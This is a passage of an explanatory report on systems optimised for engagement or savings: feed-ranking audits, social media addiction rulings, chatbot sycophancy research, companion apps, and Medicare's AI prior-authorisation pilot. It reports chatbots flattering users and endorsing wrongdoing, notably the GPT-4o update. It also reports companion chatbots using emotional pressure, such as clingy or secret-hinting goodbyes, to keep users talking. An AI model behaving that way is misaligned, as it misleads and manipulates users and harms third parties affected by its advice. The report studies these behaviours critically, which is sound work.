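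Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's preferences as what the person really wants.

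Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

While the considered self is interested, the person views 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep the person scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Those bring no value and cost W each. Therefore:

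expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app. Here are some invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
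| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The company running the feed can see how many posts people view but not their net benefit. People view 14 posts whether the content is very moreish or stays interesting for longer, but they benefit seven times as much in the second case. If the company keeps adding moreish content, use will rise steadily until people abruptly quit. If moreish posts are also more valuable, as a funny video may be, adding them increases people's benefit up to a point and then reduces it. Engagement can still be a good guide until that point.

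This theoretical model assumes that people correctly foresee how much they will get out of a visit, so anyone who would be worse off on average for using the app stays away. A real person who underestimates how long they will scroll could be worse off after every visit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy and some seemed happier, which suggests that some people do misjudge what they get out of using it.

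### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to ask whether they wanted what their feeds showed them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had picked for each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its slant and hostility.

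The newest tweets are a useful comparison because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Many earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement but did not account for whom people followed.

The table shows how much the algorithm's picks differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the newest tweets varied. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.

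| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, but overall, participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological list. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list.

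Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and they got similar results when the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets in place of the readers. But their participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and rating 20 tweets in a questionnaire is unlike scrolling past them. What people say they want may also be unreliable, since they may give the answer that sounds respectable. This is one reason economists usually put more trust in behaviour.

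The audit also measured feelings immediately after reading, and these may not last. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over two weeks to three months. That experiment changed only its participants' feeds, so it couldn't detect effects that come from writers changing what they post, such as the Polish party's turn to negative posts.

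In a newer study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which actions might cause the mismatch. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as caring, tradition or achievement, and compared these with the values each user professed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched exactly, and −1 that they were reversed. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts a person followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

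Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values. This tendency was much weaker for replies, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't match their values, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the formula that Twitter published gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A person who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues call this a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their records of personal engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, the problem is largely the weight on replies, which a platform could reduce while still using predictions of engagement.

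### What personalisation adds on Netflix

People also have far more films, songs and posts to choose from than they could look through, and a good recommendation saves them the search. Much of the evidence that personalisation works comes from studies that found people consume more with it, on services from Google News to Spotify. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) measured this for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using viewing records from two million American users and a catalogue of about 7,000 films and programmes.

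They built a statistical model of what each person would choose to watch on a given day, then simulated the same people with different recommendations. In the simulations, viewing fell by 16% when Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% when it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4% when it used the kind of algorithm it had ten years earlier. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix displayed different categories. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

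Display alone explains only a small part of why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, but Zielnicki and colleagues also compared people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users to whom it doesn't. About half of the difference in viewing arose because the people Netflix chose were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% came from choosing people on whom the recommendation had an unusually large effect, and only 7% from the effect that display has on anyone. Moderately popular titles gained the most from this targeting. People also watched a wider range of titles under the current system than under the popularity list or the older algorithm.

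This looks more like good matching than like getting people to watch things they don't really want, but the study measures viewing, and its authors "refrain from making precise claims" about how much users benefit. They say that engagement and variety correlate strongly with customers' long-term satisfaction and with whether they keep subscribing. Their caution about benefits is notable because five of the six worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

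Netflix also earns its money differently from Facebook. Its subscribers have to keep paying, which gives them a regular reason to consider whether the service is worth it, although people do forget to cancel. Users of a free app have no payment to prompt that question. The Netflix result is therefore good evidence that personalisation can help people find things they like, but we can't infer much from it about a free feed that earns more the longer they stay.

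### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether such feeds had harmed a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had addicted her and contributed to anxiety, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, along with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

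The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused the plaintiff substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, bringing Meta's total share to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*).

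Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was a video service like television and that, according to its records, she had spent an average of one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. But her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps were the cause, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. They could meet that test even if her home life had also contributed.

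Both companies asked the court for a new trial or a judgment in their favour. A judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for the design of a feed, which matters because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It doesn't show how many users are harmed, or whether the average teenager would be better off without Instagram, because the jury heard about one person's life and had no comparison group. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide more than 1,500 similar ones, but its result doesn't bind other juries, and a plaintiff with a different history might lose.

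Because of the shield, the court also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The Twitter audit covers only which posts a ranking algorithm selects, so the verdict and the audit are evidence about different parts of the product. The separation is somewhat artificial, because in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay does little harm when the next video is worth watching and much more when it only makes people want to keep watching.

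The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). That case concerned consumer protection law and Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators, so it is less relevant to engagement ranking. The first of hundreds of lawsuits by school districts and state attorneys general were due to go to trial later in 2026.

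### The European Commission's cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them, so regulators don't have to trace one person's illness to an app. In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the act. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission said that endless scrolling keeps "rewarding" people with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". That mode is close to the impulsive self in the model, which moves to the next item before the person has decided to.

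The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. If it confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app, and that no platform is used more after midnight by those aged 13 to 18. These figures are worrying, especially the use after midnight, but they measure engagement. They don't show how much of that time the children would have chosen on reflection, or how it affected their health.

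The law is also vague about what it forbids. Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She prefers to apply the term to the whole service, including the data and algorithms that choose what comes next, because a single feature such as autoplay is only part of what keeps people using it.

In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, again citing infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). In November, it turned to how content is selected, telling TikTok to change its main "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful material (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). TikTok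 called this "fundamentally inaccurate".

Researchers have also tested the common suspicion that YouTube led viewers step by step to extreme political channels. Milli and colleagues note that later studies often found that viewers reached these channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so their own choices may explain much of what they watched. That explanation fits TikTok less well, because its algorithm chooses nearly everything in the main feed and subscriptions matter much less.

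## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so a company that trains it on users' ratings changes what the answers say, whereas a social media feed can only rearrange posts that people have already written. The main risk is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

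### From ratings to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company behind ChatGPT trains its models. A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. The company decides how much weight to give each signal.

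In an invented example, a company's main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal for users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval is added at a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10. Two changes that each added 0.3 to the weight would look harmless if the company tested them separately, but together they would reverse the order.

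People usually rate an answer within seconds, before they have acted on it. That works well enough when they can see at once whether the answer is any good, as with a joke or a translation into their own language. It works badly when the result comes years later. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, uses the example of a patient deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. He compares two problems:

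treatment: choose T to maximise the expected value of U(T, X)

chat: choose A to maximise the expected value of S(A, Q)

In the first, T is the treatment, X is the patient's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and U is how good the outcome is for the patient, counting strokes, heart attacks and side effects. In the second, Q is the question someone types, A is the chatbot's answer, and S is how satisfied the user is with it. A stroke ten years later lowers U but has no effect on S.

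If the people whose ratings shaped the chatbot mostly prefer a natural lifestyle, its answers will tend to favour diet and exercise over statins, even though the raters' preferences don't affect the chance that a statin would prevent a stroke in a given patient. Weisenthal cites evidence that chatbots' medical recommendations differ depending on whether a clinician or an insurance agent asks, although the right treatment doesn't depend on who is asking.

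Training a chatbot on U would be much harder. Engineers would have to follow patients for perhaps ten years and find out how each felt about the results, since some people mind side effects more than others. Experiments would also be harder to run, because a company can show users two answers and see which they prefer, but it would need a supervised trial to give people statins at random and see who has a stroke.

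Weisenthal shows that the two goals differ, but not how often they lead to different advice. Chatbot makers also penalise a model for moving too far from the human writing it first imitated, which limits how much training on approval can change it. That writing includes medical guidelines, so a chatbot may still often give sound advice about statins, though users' ratings aren't good evidence that it does.

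### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, having seen that something was wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

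OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the weights of the reward signals or for how much each change contributed.

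Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

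The live trial could not have settled the testers' doubts. It measured thumbs ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Training had just given more weight to users' approval, so the model was likely to do well on these measures whether or not its advice had got worse. The testers' unease, though vague, was better evidence because it didn't depend on users' approval.

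OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour, even if the evidence was qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, it had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that.

### Sycophancy before preference training

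In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether users' ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by checking whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoed the user's opinions, and whether it protected the user's self-image.

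Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that raters preferred and one they rejected. On the self-image test, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53% when it had only learned to predict text, 84% after learning to imitate good answers, and 88% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data probably matter more than users' preferences.

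These results don't show that the thumbs signal was harmless in GPT-4o, because the three models learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than a stream of ratings from a product's own users. Approval may also affect the imitation stage indirectly. Some of the answers used there can come from existing models, and if those models had learned to flatter, a new one could learn to flatter by copying them. Still, if the same pattern holds in larger models, removing the approval signal would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

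### Advice about quarrels

Many people now ask chatbots about their relationships, where there is often no correct answer to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 3,027 general requests for advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of them.

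The forum's verdicts are imperfect, and Cheng and colleagues note that they probably reflect American norms. Because the study used only posts with a guilty verdict, even a fair-minded judge would have disagreed with some of the verdicts. But the forum would have to be wrong about half the time to explain a disagreement rate of 51%. The models also endorsed users' actions in 47% of the clear responses to a third set of statements, which described things like deceiving people or acting irresponsibly.

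Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the rest. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were when the chatbot took their side.

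| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants showed willingness to repair by agreeing that they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not follow them to see whether they did any of these things. The effect may have occurred because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

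The second experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from people being scolded, and a chatbot that weighed both sides might have scored nearly as well as the flattering one. The first experiment is fairer on this point, because a human consensus supported the critical answers, but its participants only imagined that the quarrel was theirs.

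If people do prefer flattery to fair advice, the mismatch sustains itself. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her sister out of a family trip, and it says she wasn't. She rates the answer highly, so training on ratings makes similar answers more likely. She also comes back with her next problem, which gives the company more use and more ratings. The advice also affects her sister, who never sees the conversation and can't rate it. A rival with a franker chatbot would get lower ratings and fewer return visits, so companies have little reason to compete on frankness.

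Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so users can't be relied on to break this cycle by noticing the flattery and discounting it. The public did object to the GPT-4o update, so people will tolerate only so much. But flattery that passes for a balanced opinion is harder to object to, and it may do more damage because people act on it.

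### Companion apps and the goodbye message

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many such apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies.

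In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, did this. Advertising alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the three apps that carried it, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, included both the highest and the lowest of the five rates.

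To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with a plain goodbye or one of five replies modelled on the apps. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies, though the plain goodbye was worded differently, and said whether they would want to stop using the app.

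| Reply to the farewell | Further time | Further messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
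| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed partly out of curiosity and anger, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and some pushed back, including one who wrote "Sorry that's a little creepy". Kleinberg and colleagues modelled the same gap between use and benefit for social media feeds, but here the researchers could measure both.

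The hint of a secret is the most troubling of the five. It kept people longest, and although they recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, they were no more likely to want to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would drop the clingy replies and keep the hint.

The effect may be small in practice, since it amounts to less than a minute and a half at the end of a conversation. In the three sets of chat records the researchers checked, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell. The share was much higher in long conversations, so the most engaged users are the most exposed. The audit also doesn't establish whether the companies designed these replies. A chatbot could have learned them by imitating romantic fiction, or from users who rewarded clinginess by replying to it. But a company can sell a companion app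 without such replies, as the example of Flourish shows.

### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention. It says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give them an answer.

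This is a better target than viewing time, and it suits a task such as booking an appointment, where anyone can see whether the user succeeded. It suits advice less well, because the woman who wanted to hear that she had treated her sister fairly also leaves with what she came for. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more willing to come back, so we can't tell from frequent visits whether people are getting good advice or flattery.

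OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. This argument is somewhat persuasive for paying customers, as it is for Netflix. It is weaker for free users, and advertising, which OpenAI does not mention in its statement, would weaken it further because advertisers pay to reach people whether or not the conversation helps them.

Some measurements suggest that newer models flatter less openly. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older kinds of sycophancy test on four recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One such test checks whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user objects. Nearly all the scores were zero, but the samples were small, and the paper's explanation is that these tests have become too easy. In 20-turn conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran through ChatGPT, the intensity of open praise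 and flattery averaged 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for its successor, GPT-5.

Subtler forms of sycophancy have been more persistent. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on quarrels from the same Reddit forum. In one test, they gave a model both sides of a quarrel in separate conversations and counted how often it told each side that they were not in the wrong. This test doesn't require a human to judge who was right, although in some quarrels perhaps neither side was. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43% of cases through its consumer app and 82% through its API, the direct connection that programmers use.

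DeepSeek's result on that test was an exception. In general, the consumer apps were more sycophantic than the APIs, with odds ratios as high as 7.56. At that ratio, a model that flattered users 30% of the time through the API would flatter them about 76% of the time in the app. One possible reason is that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 earlier studies had mainly used APIs, so those studies may have underestimated how much flattery ordinary users get.

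We can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's new use of feedback worked, because Klem and Peters didn't compare ChatGPT-5.3 with the versions before and after the April 2025 update. The scores also depend heavily on the test. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. Klem and Peters measured flattery in 2026 models, but they sent single questions by computer program, with no user to persuade. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o in their experiments and De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4, so these studies don't show whether flattery from the 2026 models still makes people less willing to apologise.

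## What happens when a tool is judged by savings or speed?

A company that reviews medical treatment for an insurer may gain when patients go without it. In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began a pilot that pays review companies a share of the money they save the program. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state and encouraged the companies to use AI.

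The companies carry out prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. Private insurers routinely require this, including those in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare had required it for only a short list of services.

### The case for checking first

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor who does more earns more, whether or not the patient benefits. An advisory commission to Congress found that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value care, meaning services that have little or no clinical benefit or whose risks outweigh their benefits. *Denying Coverage with AI*, an article from CEPR, a think tank that opposes the pilot, cites this figure and accepts that the government has a legitimate interest in stopping such waste.

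Doctors apply skin substitutes to severe or chronic wounds. Traditional Medicare spent about $510 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The 2024 amount was 83% of traditional Medicare's spending on all the services in the pilot. Federal inspectors had reported unusual billing patterns and several frauds.

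Software could also spare honest doctors a wait. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans approve requests almost instantly when the clinical criteria are very clear.

However, the skin-substitute figures support the pilot less than they seem to. Most of the increase came from the average price per service, which rose from $2,300 to $21,200, and prior authorisation has no direct effect on prices. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a fixed rate of $127.28 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes nationwide, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects this change alone to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

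The pilot mainly affects patients who don't receive skin substitutes. Of the 1.1 million people who received a service included in the pilot in 2024, 86% had treatment for orthopaedic pain and 9.3% had skin substitutes. Spending on the included services other than skin substitutes had risen 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Medicare's overall outpatient spending. Some of the pain treatments may still be wasteful, but the rapid growth in spending isn't evidence that they are.

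### From request to decision

Suppose a doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection, a shot near the spine for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last updated May 2026), the doctor's office sends the request and medical records to the review company, directly or through one of Medicare's regional contractors. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the pilot does not change. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days.

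A clinician must review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. Critics doubt that busy clinicians will often overrule the software. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

She can't yet appeal formally, because Medicare allows appeals only after it has denied a claim for payment. To appeal, she would have to give the injection, bill Medicare and be refused, with no guarantee that she would be paid. She could also skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and send the bill, but Medicare would then hold the payment while the company reviewed the records.

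### What a denial is worth

CMS pays a company for each denial that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area on a visit that includes the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60 to 84%, and 90% for one that earns less.

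Reports of the companies' share differ. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put it at up to 20% when it sued CMS for records in March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). The guide lists 25%. CMS revised the guide in December 2025 to match an amendment to the companies' contracts, so the lower figure may reflect earlier terms.

For a service with a benchmark of $1,000, a denial at 25% is worth $250 before deductions, and an approval is worth nothing. If 8% of denials are later reversed, the average value of a denial falls to $230. Here is how further deductions would change that average, with an invented discount of 10%.

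| Denials reversed | Discount | Quality multiplier | Average payment per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | $250 |
| 8% | None | 100% | $230 |
| 8% | None | 90% | $207 |
| 8% | 10% | 90% | $186 |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | $101 |

The 8% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate in Medicare Advantage. According to CEPR, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 9.6% of all denials. The rate in WISeR could be much higher, because a successful resubmission within 120 days also cancels the payment and is easier than an appeal.

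CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the terms discourage wrongful denials. CMS takes back the payment if a later appeal succeeds. A company earns only one payment per patient for a given service, no matter how many times it denies the request, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission. In the example, denying requests without good reason would lose money if those costs averaged more than $230. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

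The threat of removal probably deters companies more than the quality multiplier does. A company with the worst possible score keeps 90% of its payments, so it could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more denials that stand.

The larger weakness is that these payments are cancelled only when someone successfully contests the denial. If a patient gives up, the company earns the same amount whether the treatment was useless or badly needed. WISeR can therefore pay companies for wrongful denials, whereas wrongful flags added nothing to the manager's total in the earlier example of a benefit office judged by the money it recovers.

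The pilot also exempts doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests and 90% are approved. This spares careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but a company earns nothing from exempt doctors, and its own decisions determine who reaches 90%. CMS at least prevents companies from setting a stricter threshold.

CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. Medicare could have avoided this by paying for reviews whatever their outcome, which would have removed the reward for wrongful denials but also the reward for finding waste. It already pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*).

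### Fewer injections, for unknown reasons

In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett on the pilot's first six months. They used health records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 49,000 clinics to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before and after January 2026. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other states from the change in the pilot states. This would remove a nationwide trend, such as doctors everywhere giving fewer injections. The method assumes that both groups of states would have followed similar trends without the pilot.

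HealthDay (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other covered services by 19.5%. The researchers found no significant change in services that Medicare had planned to include but had not yet put under review. This makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the fall, because a general decline in such treatments in those states would probably have affected these services too.

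Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three, while the effect on the other services hardly changed. The drop may have happened because the companies worked through their early backlogs or because doctors learned which records to send.

None of this shows whether patients needed the missing care, as Neprash says. The study only counted treatments. On a savings measure, a missing injection looks the same whether the patient avoided a pointless procedure, was still waiting for one he needed, or had a doctor who gave up on the paperwork.

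Independent doctors could check a random sample of denials against Medicare's rules. Federal reviewers did this for Medicare Advantage and found that 13% of the denials in their sample should have been approved, according to CEPR. WISeR may have a different rate because it covers different services and pays its reviewers differently. This check would miss patients whose doctors never sent a request, so researchers would also need to track people's pain and mobility.

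### What the released records show

EFF's lawsuit has led CMS to release contracts, status reports and letters from the pilot's first months. Many concern delays. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the company handling New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Later that month, it told Zyter in Arizona that no decision letters had gone out. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF.

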